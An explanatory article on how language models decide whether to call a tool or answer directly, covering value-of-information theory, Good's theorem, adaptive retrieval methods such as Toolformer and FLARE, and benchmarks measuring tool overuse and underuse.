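# Whether a language model should call a tool or answer directly: value of information, overuse and underuse

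## What is a model choosing between when it can call a tool?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, picks a token, appends it and repeats. On its own, it can use only that text and its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers now routinely connect these models to outside software such as search engines, calculators and code interpreters. The model uses this software by writing a tool call, a structured request that the software executes before returning the result.

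For each question, a model with access to a tool can either answer directly or call the tool first. The right choice depends on whether the result would improve the answer enough to justify the time and money the call takes. Searching for the capital of France is a mistake because the result would add nothing new. It is also a mistake to skip the search when asked about yesterday's election result, since the answer would be a guess.

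### Parametric knowledge and where it runs out

Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its trained weights alone. It is large, but it has fairly predictable kinds of gaps.

Rare facts are the best documented gap in what models know. Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, wrote 14,000 questions from entries in the fact database Wikidata and used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. GPT-3, a leading model of the time, correctly answered about 35% of all the questions but only 19% of the 4,000 on the least-visited subjects. A far smaller model, with 6 billion weights, answered 15% of those 4,000 correctly. GPT-3's extra size helped it recall many more popular facts but very few more obscure ones.

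Those models are long obsolete. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, had seven newer models describe 500 entities taken from real chat logs. Without any tool, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 out of 1, and six open models scored between 0.58 and 0.70. These scores aren't comparable with the older ones because the test is different, but their spread shows that one model can know the answer to a question that another doesn't.

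A model's training data stop at some date, so they don't cover more recent events. The model's answers can be out of date even relative to that cutoff. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that Llama 2 tended to answer with facts from around 2019, even though its training data reached into 2022.

Models fail at long arithmetic for another reason. A model can have learned the rule for multiplication and still get a digit wrong while applying it. Wu and colleagues based one of their tests on squaring numbers of 4 to 40 digits because models can't reliably do this unaided. Each step of any long procedure is another chance of error, and Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* that an early mistake can derail everything after it. Some factual questions also require several steps. Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2024),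 in *Adaptive-RAG*, give the example of when the people who captured Malakoff came to the region around Philipsburg, which takes four steps of reasoning to answer.

A model's knowledge boundary, the line between what it answers reliably and what it does not, is blurrier than this list suggests. The 2024 survey places a fact within the *parametric* boundary if at least one phrasing of the question gets the right answer with a probability above some threshold, and within the *outward* boundary only if every phrasing that testers tried does so. Many facts fall between the two, stored in the weights but produced only when the question is worded the right way. A model's tone is not a reliable sign of where the boundary lies, because models often give wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

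### One question, step by step

OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, gives the example of a user who types "what is the weather in Paris?" into an application built on a language model. The example has five steps.

1. The application sends the question to the model together with a description of each available tool: a name such as get_weather, a line on what the tool does, and the arguments it accepts. OpenAI's software inserts these descriptions into the system message, the standing instructions that precede the user's text. They take up room there, and OpenAI bills them as input even if no call follows.
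2. The model generates its output, which can open as an answer or as a call. Here it is a call, naming get_weather with Paris as the location.
3. The application runs the code that contacts a weather service. The model has no part in this step.
4. The application sends a second request containing everything so far plus the result, 25 degrees Celsius.
5. The model continues from this longer text, either with the final answer or with a further call.

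The model's weights don't change. The result helps only because it becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next token. With some tools, the company that hosts the model also handles the third step. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the developer's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's machines.

Saying that the model "decides" in the second step is harmless shorthand for a mechanism that is easy to see in an early system. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to open every call with a special marker. When the model reached the point where a result should follow, the software paused generation, ran the tool, inserted the result and resumed generation. Whether a call happened depended on how probable the opening marker was at a given position.

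Under the ordinary rule, a tool call starts only if the marker is the single most probable token. With this rule, the model called a tool on 40.3% of questions in one factual test and 8.5% in another. When a call could start whenever the marker was among the ten most probable tokens, the rates rose to 98.1% and 100% with the same weights. The call rate therefore depends on the settings as well as the model.

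In the first test, the model under the strict rule was right on 44.3% of the questions it answered directly. With tools switched off, it was right on 34.9% of all questions, so under the strict rule it was skipping the tool on questions it could handle. That pattern disappeared under the loose rule, although overall accuracy rose from 47.8% to 53.5%.

Developers can also decide for the model whether it calls a tool. OpenAI's setting for this, tool_choice, defaults to "auto", which lets the model decide. "Required" forces at least one call, another option forces a call to one named tool, and "none" has the same effect as offering no tools. Anthropic's options are nearly the same. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the software forces a call by writing the beginning of the model's reply, so that the model can only continue it as a call. To guide the choice without forcing it, OpenAI advises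 developers to state in the system message when to use each tool and when not to.

### Needed or not, called or not

Two yes-or-no facts describe each case. The first is need, which means that this model fails to answer this question well enough without the tool. The second is whether the model called the tool.

| | The model calls the tool | The model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool needed** | Warranted call, provided the tool helps | Underuse, provided the tool would have helped |
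| **Tool not needed** | Overuse | Sound direct answer |

Overuse is calling a tool when the model would have answered as well without it. Underuse is answering directly when the model needed a tool that would have helped. The top row includes provisos because a tool doesn't always help a model that needs it. Mallen and colleagues ran GPT-3 on their questions twice, once alone and once with a single paragraph that a search program had retrieved from Wikipedia. GPT-3 was right both times on 24% of questions and wrong both times on 49%. The paragraph corrected a wrong answer on 17% and turned a right answer into a wrong one on the remaining 10%.

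By that count, GPT-3 needed help on 66% of the questions and got it on 17%. Whether retrieval helped depended mostly on the paragraph retrieved, which contained the correct answer in 88% of the rescued cases and only 14% of the spoiled ones. GPT-3 would have answered 41% of the questions correctly by always retrieving, 34% by never retrieving, and 51% by choosing perfectly for each question. A current search engine should do better than one paragraph from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, leaving fewer questions that the model gets wrong both with and without retrieval. But neither the weights nor the tool will be able to answer some questions, and for those the best output may be abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer.

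### A calculator, a code interpreter and a search engine

How much harm a wrong choice does depends heavily on the tool. The calculator in Wu and colleagues' experiments runs locally, is free and returns the same unambiguous number each time, so an unneeded call wastes only a few tokens and a moment. But the model must still choose the right calculation. In one call generated by Schick and colleagues' method, attached to a sentence about "85 patients (23%)", the calculator correctly divides 85 by 23, but the result, 3.70, is useless.

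Code execution can handle long procedures that a calculator can't, such as sorting a table or simulating a process over a thousand steps. The same program on the same input normally gives the same output. Most of the effort goes into writing the program, which takes many more tokens than an arithmetic expression. The main risk is that the program runs without errors but solves the wrong problem. A crash is less serious because the error message is added to the context and the model can then correct the program.

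Web search is the difficult case because results can vary from one query to the next, extracts can be irrelevant or false, and providers charge for the service. In Wu and colleagues' set-up, a query returns up to five results, each with a title, a short extract and an address. The charges in that experiment were small, at $0.94 and $5.80 for GPT-5.5's searches over the whole 500-entity task when the model chose when to search. Retrieved text also gives the model more to process, and Mallen and colleagues found that it nearly doubled the time per question for one older model. A needless search can do harm, as the 10% of spoiled answers showed. Zhang and colleagues note that most methods for governing tool use decide whether to call a tool but don't address how to handle errors in what it returns.

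### A short history, 2022 to 2024

Researchers were looking for a good rule for when to call a tool well before today's models existed, mostly for retrieval, which means fetching documents and adding them to the prompt. The methods below are dated, but each uses a different proxy for whether the model needs the tool, and those proxies are still in use.

Mallen and colleagues built a system that retrieved only when the subject of the question had fewer page views than a threshold, which they tuned separately for each type of question, such as birthplaces or film directors. The best version reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above any system that treated all questions alike, and for GPT-3 the rule cut running costs by up to half. It did little for small models, which stored so few facts reliably that retrieving almost every time worked best. The method also requires a question with an identifiable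 subject whose popularity someone can look up.

*Toolformer* replaced popularity with a direct test of whether a result helps. Schick and colleagues had a model scatter possible calls through ordinary web text, ran them all, and then measured how well the model predicted the words that actually came next. The measure was a loss, which is lower when the model gives the true next tokens higher probability. It covered the five tokens after the call, with the nearest counting most. Write L⁺ for the loss when the model sees the call and its result. Write L⁻ for the lower of two other losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but no result. A call stayed in the training data only if

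L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold set for each tool. The second comparison inside L⁻ is the clever part. Merely writing out a good question can make the answer easier to predict, and the filter gives no credit for that, only for what the tool brought back. A query for the length of the Nile, placed just before the figure, scored 2.08. The division of 85 by 23 scored −0.02.

The filter was imperfect: a search prompted by the advertising phrase "fast train to success" scored 0.92 even though it returned an irrelevant article about a pop song. Schick and colleagues acknowledge that the filter also ignored how much computation a call takes. It scored each call using the result and the text that followed, whereas the trained model has to decide whether to make a call before it sees any result.

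Three later methods, often grouped as adaptive retrieval, moved the judgement to the moment of answering. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, which drafts the next sentence without searching and checks the probability of each token. If any token falls below a threshold, the system searches and rewrites the sentence. FLARE requires no training, but it assumes that low probability marks missing knowledge, so it misses confident errors. An error in the draft can also mislead the search, as when a draft says Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania instead of the University of Delaware. To prevent this, FLARE blanks out the doubtful words before searching or turns them into a question.

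*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to emit a special token indicating whether to retrieve, and developers could adjust how probable a "yes" had to be before a search began. The training labels for whether web documents would improve a response came from GPT-4 and from a smaller model trained to reproduce GPT-4's labels. These labels are a weak point because they were not based on testing whether the model being trained could answer the question alone.

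Jeong and colleagues came closer to such a test. They ran each training question through three strategies (no retrieval, one retrieval, several in sequence) and labelled it with the simplest one that gave the right answer. They then trained a small classifier to predict the label from the question. When all three strategies failed, they chose the label based on the question's dataset, using one retrieval for questions written to need a single document and several for the rest. The classifier therefore learned from some questions labelled as needing retrieval even though retrieval had not helped answer them.

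Zhang and colleagues see the field moving away from thresholds applied while the model runs, which they call "simple but brittle", and towards training the model to make the judgement itself. Two ideas recur in the newer work. The first is the hidden state, a long vector of numbers that the model computes at every layer and token position and uses in its later computation. Wu and colleagues take the hidden state at the final token of the prompt, before the model begins its answer, and train a small classifier to predict from it whether the model needs the tool.

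The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many complete attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. What the model learns depends on what the rule measures. If the rule measures only whether the final answer is correct, a correct answer reached with ten searches gets the same reward as one reached with none.

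## When is a tool call worth its cost?

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has an exact definition of what a piece of information is worth. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, set it out in a 1966 essay, *Information Value Theory*, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. The value of information is the expected payoff of the best action after seeing the information, minus the expected payoff of the best action before seeing it. "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols,

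value = Σₖ P(k) · maxₐ E[U(a) | k] − maxₐ E[U(a)],

where k runs over the results that might come back, a over the available actions, and U is the payoff. Nobody knows the result in advance, so the first term considers each possible result in turn, takes the best action for that result, and then averages.

Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company's own cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. With no further information, the best bid is 1.25 and the expected profit is 27/96. Howard then imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal one of the two unknowns. Knowing its own cost would raise the company's expected profit to 28/96, while knowing the rival bid would raise it to 54/96. The rival bid is only twice as uncertain as the cost, but learning it is worth 27 times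 as much because the company can act on it by bidding just below the rival, or by staying out if the rival's bid is lower than its own expected cost.

The amount of uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to the value of removing it. Howard raised this objection to attempts to value information using Claude Shannon's information theory, which considers only probabilities. If losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally improbable, news of either carries the same amount of information in Shannon's sense. The same objection applies to FLARE, which searches whenever a token in its draft has a low probability. A low probability may show that the model is unsure, but it doesn't show whether a search would help or whether an error would matter.

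The value of perfect information is an upper limit on the value of a tool call, because no real source can be worth more than a flawless one. A model that answers some kind of question correctly 97% of the time could gain at most three percentage points of accuracy from a flawless source. If that gain wouldn't justify a search, the quality of the search engine doesn't matter.

### The rule for a single call

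Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, apply this comparison to a model with two options, answering from memory or calling a tool and then answering. Let p₀ be the probability of a right answer from memory and p₁ the probability with the tool. Let R be the reward for a right answer, and let C₀ and C₁ be the costs of the two options in the same units as R. The expected payoffs are p₀R − C₀ and p₁R − C₁. The call is better when the second is larger, which rearranges to

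p₁ − p₀ > (C₁ − C₀) / R.

In words, the gain in the probability of a right answer must exceed the extra cost divided by the reward.

Suppose a model has a 0.70 chance of answering a question correctly alone and a 0.90 chance with a search, and searching carries a penalty equal to 5% of the reward for a correct answer. The gain of 0.20 exceeds the penalty of 0.05, so the model should search. If the chances are instead 0.97 alone and 0.92 with a search, searching lowers the chance of a correct answer by 0.05, so the model should answer directly even if there is no penalty.

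Whether a gain in accuracy justifies a tool call depends on how much a right answer is worth. If a search costs five cents and raises the chance of a right answer by two percentage points, it is worth making only when a right answer is worth more than $2.50. Most pub-quiz questions don't meet that threshold, but a question about the filing deadline on a large tax bill does.

A tool call can also use fewer resources than answering directly. Multiplying two long numbers in writing might take a model hundreds of tokens, while a calculator call takes one short line. Under the rule, the model should then use the calculator even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

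Cost here includes fees, tokens and waiting time. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, describe a single cost figure as shorthand for several costs and suggest treating privacy and safety as fixed limits when pricing them would be inappropriate. A developer might forbid any search query containing a patient's name, however much the search would help.

They also state Howard's rule for a model with several tools. The model should choose the option with the highest expected value for its later decision, minus the option's cost. One option is always to commit now at no cost. The rule can only rank the available tools. If a question requires an experiment and the model has only a search engine, even perfect estimates won't lead it to the right action.

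Zeng and colleagues use their inequality to explain overuse in two ways. First, training may not penalize calls, which makes the right-hand side zero, so any improvement, even 0.0001, justifies a call. Second, a model can act only on its estimates of p₀ and p₁. On the question where the true chances are 0.97 and 0.92, a model that behaves as though they were 0.70 and 1.00 will call for an apparent gain of 0.30, although the call lowers the true chance by 0.05.

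Zeng and colleagues found that access to tools lowered average accuracy on easy arithmetic questions. A call that lowers accuracy isn't worth making even if it carries no penalty, so the lack of a penalty can't fully explain these calls. Wrong estimates of how much a call will help are an obvious candidate for another cause.

### When the model can decline to answer

The two-option rule assumes that the model has to give an answer. Suppose instead that it can abstain, and that a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −2, and abstention 0. A model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 if it answers, so it should abstain when p is below two thirds.

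Suppose a model scores 1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If it has a 0.60 chance of being right alone and a 0.90 chance with a tool, it would score −0.20 on average by answering directly and 0.70 by answering with the tool. The call is worth 0.70 before its cost, rather than the full 0.90 difference, because the model's best option without the tool is to abstain. If the call costs 0.80, using the tool is still better than answering directly, but the average score after the cost is −0.10, which is worse than abstaining.

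The option to abstain also changes which questions benefit most from a call. If the tool always brings the model to 0.90, the call is worth 0.70 at every starting probability up to two thirds. A model with a 0.10 chance of being right gains as much from the call as one with a 0.60 chance, because both would otherwise have abstained. Above two thirds, the value falls quickly, to 0.30 at a starting probability of 0.80 and to zero at 0.90. The penalty for errors makes the call more valuable to a model that would have answered anyway. Without it, the call at 0.80 would have been worth only 0.10.

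The figure of 0.70 is slightly too low if the model can tell a good search result from a bad one. Suppose four searches in five return a useful page, after which the model is right with probability 0.975. The fifth returns something irrelevant, and the model is then right with probability 0.60. The average probability of being right is still 0.90. But a model that abstains after an irrelevant result has an expected score of 0.925 after a useful page and 0 after an irrelevant one, which averages 0.74. Howard's definition requires the best action after each possible result, so 0.74 is the correct value. His bidder benefits in the same way by not bidding when the rival's price is too low.

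### Need, utility and affordability

Wu and colleagues divide the decision into three measurable parts. They run every question once without the tool and once with the model required to call it, and score both answers from 0 to 1. The score is s₀ without the tool and s₁ with it.

- *Need* is present when s₀ falls below a threshold for acceptable quality.
- *Utility* is s₁ − s₀, which can be positive, zero or negative.
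- *Affordability* is whether the utility justifies the cost, given a price for each call or a limit on the number of calls.

Need limits utility, because s₁ can't exceed 1 and so utility can't exceed 1 − s₀. A better model therefore has less to gain from a call and more to lose. For example, a model that scores 0.85 alone can gain at most 0.15 from any tool, but it can lose as much as 0.85 if the tool misleads it completely.

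Need and utility can disagree because the threshold makes need a yes-or-no matter. With a threshold of 0.90, a model that scores 0.92 does not need a tool, even if a call would raise its score to 0.99. As Wu and colleagues point out, need depends only on the model and the question. Utility also depends on the tool, so estimating it for a web search requires predicting what the search engine will return.

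Utility in this sense is measured after the fact, whereas Howard's value is an expectation formed beforehand. Suppose a model is given 100 questions like the earlier one, with a 0.70 chance of answering each correctly without the tool and 0.90 with it. It might answer 65 correctly either way, 25 only with the tool, 5 only without it, and 5 not at all. Always calling gives 90 right answers. Someone who had already seen both sets of results would call on just the 25 and get 95. A model that has only the two probabilities can't identify those 25, so calling is the correct decision on all 100 questions, including the five where the call turns a right answer into a wrong one.

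Wu and colleagues treat the score from choosing in hindsight whether to search as an upper bound. On their task of describing 500 entities, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 with no searches and 0.86 when it had to search every time. Choosing the better option for each entity in hindsight gave 0.94, with searches on 39% of entities. Some of that improvement may be luck, because GPT-5.5 ran at a setting that makes its output vary between runs. If a model were right 70% of the time, independently on each run, picking the better of two runs for every question would give 91%, so even a useless tool would appear to add 21 points.

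If a model may make at most K calls over a set of questions, and all calls cost the same, it should call the tool on the questions with the largest positive gains, up to K of them. This maximizes the total gain because replacing a chosen question with an omitted one that has a larger gain raises the total, as does dropping a call with a negative gain.

Suppose five questions arrive in order, with gains from a tool call of 0, 0.10, 0.40, −0.15 and 0.25, and the budget is two calls. Calling on the third and fifth questions gives the largest total gain, 0.65. A model that calls whenever it can will use both calls on the first two questions and gain 0.10. Wu and colleagues score a model's use of a budget in much this way, counting only the first K calls it makes.

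In practice, questions arrive one at a time, so nobody can rank them in advance, but a developer can get the same result by setting a penalty for each call. In the example, any penalty between 0.10 and 0.25 would lead a well-informed model to call the tool on exactly the two right questions. When calls differ in cost, gain per unit of cost is a better guide than gain alone, although it doesn't always give the best set of calls.

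### Why free information shouldn't hurt, and why it does

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected payoff of an ideally rational agent. His proof answered a question the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. A horse may have one probability of winning given that a champion jockey is riding it, and another given that fact and many more. Ayer asked why a bettor should prefer the second probability if each is correct relative to its evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces versions of Good's argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw.

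To prove this, let f(a, k) be the part of action a's expected payoff that comes from cases where the result is k. An agent that acts without looking must choose one action for all results, so its best expected payoff is maxₐ Σₖ f(a, k). An agent that looks first can choose a different action for each result, so its best expected payoff is Σₖ maxₐ f(a, k). The second sum can't be smaller than the first, because the agent can still choose the same action for every result. The two are equal when one action is best for every result, and the information is then worth nothing.

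A small example illustrates the theorem and how a real model can violate it. A question has two possible answers, A and B, and a free source gives the right one 80% of the time.

If the model's probability for A is 0.60, it should follow the source. It will then be right 80% of the time instead of 60%.

If a model gives A a probability of 0.90 and the source is right 80% of the time, the model should answer A whichever answer the source gives. Even when the source gives B, A remains more likely, by 0.18 (0.90 × 0.20) to 0.08 (0.10 × 0.80). An ideal agent therefore gains nothing from the source and stays at 90% accuracy, while a model that copies the source drops to 80%.

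Copying breaks Good's assumption that the agent updates its beliefs correctly, by weighing new evidence against what it already knew. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that answer questions about images. Each image contained a certain object, and the model received a line of text in place of a real object detector's output. When the text correctly reported the object, the model's average probability that the object was visible was 0.993. When the text falsely reported that the detector had found nothing, the average fell to 0.142. Telling the model to distrust tool output that contradicted the image raised that average only to 0.461.

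Some reduction would have been reasonable, since a detector's report is evidence. But if the model began with a probability of 0.99, Bayes's rule would justify a drop to about 0.14 only if a "nothing found" report were about 600 times as probable when the object is absent as when it is present. A detector that missed even one visible object in a hundred would be far too unreliable to justify that drop.

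The proof also assumes that the agent can ignore what it has learned. A language model can't ignore a search result in the way the proof requires, because the result stays in the text it works from. Zeng and colleagues suggest that tools reduce accuracy on easy questions because their output lengthens the text without adding anything useful, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

The theorem also requires that looking something up does not change the situation. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an online essay, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and examines the presuppositions behind his proof. Information can do harm, for example, in an exam that deducts marks for looking anything up. Counting the deduction as a cost would save the theorem, but only because the information would then not be free. Web search raises a more serious version of the problem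 because a page can contain instructions planted to redirect the model.

Good's theorem still holds when a search engine sometimes returns false information. If a page gives the wrong date, the only thing learned for certain is that the page gives that date, and an ideal agent would treat this as evidence of limited weight. Good's proof assumes evidence learned for certain, but *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to agents whose evidence is itself uncertain. Problems arise when a model relies on the search engine more than the engine's record warrants.

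### The cost of deciding

Good's ideal agent works out all these quantities without using any computation, but a language model has to use some to decide whether to call a tool. If it reasons in writing, it may produce hundreds of tokens about whether to search.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald addressed this problem in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), where metareasoning means reasoning about which computations to perform. They treated a computation as an action like any other, which takes time and helps only if it leads to a better choice. For example, it doesn't help a chess program to examine a line of play that can't change its next move. Calculating the exact value of a computation could take longer than the computation itself, so Russell and Wefald used quicker approximations. One was to value each step as if the agent had to act immediately after it.

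The same reasoning puts an upper limit on the value of deliberating about a tool call. Suppose half of a model's questions are easy and half are hard. Its chance of answering an easy question correctly is 0.97 alone and 0.92 with the tool. For a hard question, the chances are 0.40 and 0.90. Each call carries a penalty of 0.05 of the reward.

| Policy | Average payoff per question |
|---|---|
| Never call | 0.685 |
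| Always call | 0.86 |
| Call on the hard questions only | 0.91 |

Sorting the questions perfectly is worth 0.05 more than always calling. If deciding uses up that much value, the model should call every time without deliberating. Imperfect sorting is worth less. Sorting adds nothing if calls use no resources and do no harm on easy questions, which is nearly true of a calculator. Deliberation is worthwhile when calls use many resources or can mislead, as with web search, and most worthwhile when deciding takes little compute. Developers therefore have reason to prefer a small classifier to a long passage of written reasoning.

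Metareasoning also explains why a calculator can be valuable. In Good's framework, an ideal agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows, including the square of every 40-digit number, so a calculator would give it no new information. A real model benefits from one because it can't do such calculations reliably. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan account for this by making the value of a result depend on the particular agent, so that putting existing evidence into a more usable form can count as a gain.

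Whether a model needs a tool depends on how much effort it puts into answering without one. A model that gets a problem wrong in one line may get it right after a page of working, so thinking longer is an alternative to calling a tool. A tool call should be compared with the best use the model could make of the same time and money.

Judging one step at a time can undervalue a search, because pieces of information can be worth more together than separately. In Howard's bidding problem, knowing the company's own cost is worth 1/96 and knowing the rival bid is worth 27/96, but knowing both is worth 29/96, which is more than the sum. The difference can be much larger in questions that take several searches, such as the earlier one about when the people who captured Malakoff came to the region around Philipsburg. A search that identifies those people doesn't supply the date, so a rule that assumes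 the model must answer straight afterwards may give the search no value, even though the later searches depend on it.

Liu, Song and colleagues train a controller that approves or blocks each proposed call. They define the value of a call as the probability of a correct final answer if the call goes ahead, minus the probability if it doesn't. Any single run shows only one of those outcomes, so they instead count a call as worthwhile if it immediately changes a wrong answer into a right one and the final answer is also right. They acknowledge that this rule can reject calls that would only have helped later.

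### Calling only when necessary

Wang and colleagues defend the stricter position stated in their title, *Agent Should Invoke External Tools Only When Epistemically Necessary*. According to the summary in *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026), a call is necessary when internal reasoning alone can't resolve the uncertainty in a task. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) attributes a closely related view to Wang and colleagues, that the line between calling a tool and answering directly should match the boundary of what the model knows.

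The value-of-information rule reduces to a knowledge boundary, a single line between questions the model should answer alone and questions it should look up, if the tool brings the model to the same probability of success, q, on every question and each call adds the same cost, C. The model should then call the tool whenever p₀ < q − C/R. The position of this boundary depends on the quality of the tool, the cost of a call and the reward for a right answer, so it can't be set from the model's knowledge alone.

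The two rules give different results when the conditions don't hold. In the table below, "reliable" means that the model has at least a 0.80 probability of answering correctly without the tool. The reward for a correct answer is 1, and a wrong answer carries no extra penalty.

| Case | Alone | With tool | Cost of call | Value of information | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool fills a gap | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.05 | Call | Call |
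| A cheap check on a probably right answer | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Call | Don't call |
| Neither model nor tool can answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Don't call | Call |
| The tool misleads | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 | Don't call | Don't call |

In the second case, the model is reliable by the chosen standard, so the call is unnecessary. Yet it would remove nine errors in every hundred answers, at a cost of a hundredth of the reward per call, and anyone asking about a drug dose would want the check. A defender of necessity could sensibly reply that 0.90 isn't reliable enough for a drug dose and raise the standard to 0.95. But the standard then rises with the stakes, and setting it properly for each question requires the same comparison of gain and cost as the value-of-information rule.

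The third case depends on how one reads the word "only". Taken literally, the position forbids unnecessary calls but doesn't require every necessary one, so a model could skip a call that would fail. But if the model must call a tool exactly when it doesn't know the answer, it has to call even for questions no search can settle, such as what was said in a private conversation that nobody recorded. Where errors carry a penalty, the model should abstain on such questions, but a rule that allows only calling or answering leaves out that option.

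Wu and colleagues combine the two approaches. A model should first establish whether it needs help and, if it does, call a tool only when the expected utility is positive. This rule avoids the pointless call in the third case, but it still excludes the quick check in the second unless the threshold for acceptable quality accounts for the stakes.

The best argument for necessity is practical, since it requires only an estimate of how well the model will do without the tool. The value-of-information rule also requires an estimate of how well the model will do with the tool, and an error in either estimate can lead to a bad decision. A model that overrates its tools will search far too often even if it follows the rule faithfully. Wu and colleagues also found that need was easier than utility to predict from a model's hidden states. For a tool that runs quickly and nearly always works, such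 as a calculator, a sound estimate of need may be enough. But a model may need help that a web search can't provide, and an estimate of need won't show that.

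## How can one tell whether a call was needed?

Whether a model needed a tool depends on what it would have answered without one. Once the model has called the tool, nobody sees that answer, so a record of the conversation can't show whether the call was necessary. Researchers have to establish need separately. Some judge it from the content of the question. Others build questions whose difficulty they control, run the model many times without tools, or run it on the same question with and without the tool. These methods often disagree, and some of them, if used carelessly, can make a useless tool look valuable.

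### One label for every model

The simplest method is to label each question once, for all models, as needing a tool or not. The MetaTool benchmark (Yue Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses such labels to test whether a model knows when to use a tool, and separately tests which tool it picks. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) object in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* that such benchmarks take their labels from human annotators or a strong language model, and mostly cover obvious cases such as fetching live weather data or paraphrasing a paragraph.

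A label shared by all models works well for the obvious cases. No model's weights contain today's weather or a private customer record, and no model can send an email without software that sends it. A shared label fails when one model needs a tool for a problem and another doesn't. When Cheng and colleagues tested models individually, by a method described below, Qwen3-8B needed a calculator on 14% of their arithmetic problems and Llama-3.2-3B on 52%. A shared label would therefore be wrong for one of the two models on at least 38% of the problems.

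The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard benchmark for tool use, includes a test in which none of the available tools suits the question, so the right response is to make no call. This tests utility more than need. A model asked about the weather does need help, but if its only tool is a currency converter, calling it won't provide that help.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) points out that the tools in BFCL's test often have so little to do with the question that the mismatch is easy to spot, and that the test checks only whether the model makes a call, not what it does instead. Their own benchmark uses closer mismatches, such as a question about students' grades when the only tool searches a database of student records. They started from BFCL questions that require a tool and wrote up to three versions of each: one that the tool can answer, one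 that leaves out a detail the tool requires, and one that asks for something related that the tool can't supply.

The model has four possible responses: answer directly, call the tool, ask the user for the missing detail, or say that it can't answer. Ross and colleagues compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the text of each response, rather than asking it to pick a letter, to avoid errors caused by the order of the options.

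All 3,652 test questions in *When2Call* require live data, a database or some other tool, so a direct answer is never correct. A model that always chose to call a tool would be right 35% of the time. The eight models that Ross and colleagues tested were right 43% to 51% of the time, and most rarely admitted that they couldn't answer. *When2Call* shows whether a model recognizes that a call can't work. It can't detect needless searches, because it has no questions that a model could answer from what it already knows.

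### Comparing what models say with what they do

Li and colleagues applied fixed labels to longer tasks and also measured which tools a model lists as necessary. They first had two language models sort tools using six questions: whether the tool changes anything in the outside world, and whether it requires private data, live data, an unusual medium such as 3D models, difficult computation, or more data than fits in a prompt. A tool is external if any answer is a clear yes, and internal only if every answer is no. Three human annotators agreed with the result on 90% of a sample of 400 tools.

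Li and colleagues generated 1,076 tasks from these tools. In 310 of them every step requires an external tool, in 398 "internal" tasks no step does, and the other 368 are mixed, like a request for the capital of France and today's weather there. Each of 18 models took two tests on every task. In the "knowing" test, the model couldn't act and had to name the tools it would need. In the "acting" test, it worked freely while the software recorded its calls. The score in each test is the number of tools that appear in both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The correct list for an internal task is empty, so a model scores 1 if it names or calls nothing and 0 otherwise.

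The table gives average scores as percentages for five of the models. The last column is the share of internal tasks that GPT-4.1 judged to be correctly solved.

| Model | External, knowing | External, acting | Internal, knowing | Internal, acting | Internal tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97 | 81 | 94 | 59 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 94 | 68 | 33 | 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 98 | 96 | 45 | 14 | 96 |
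| Qwen3-Max | 99 | 96 | 13 | 19 | 96 |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct | 99 | 57 | 8 | 45 | 90 |

All 18 models scored at least 96% for knowing on the external tasks, but a model that named every tool on offer would also do well there. Qwen3-Max's score of 13% on internal tasks suggests that it does nearly this. Scores on the mixed tasks also suggest that models name unnecessary tools. Naming both tools when only one is necessary earns 50%, and 12 of the 18 models scored between 51% and 61%.

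On internal tasks, several models named no tool and then called one anyway. GPT-5 did so on 39% of these tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking on 42%. Li and colleagues score each model by the harmonic mean of knowing and acting, which is high only when both are high. GPT-5 has the highest average score at 70, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 66.

The internal label is the weak point in Li and colleagues' evaluation, because the models were never required to solve these tasks without tools. GPT-5 avoided tools on 59% of internal tasks and solved 61%, while Qwen3-Max avoided them on only 19% and solved 96%. If the tasks were well within both models' abilities, GPT-5 shouldn't have failed so many while using tools less often. The judge may have been harsh on some models, but some of the calls counted as overuse may also have helped.

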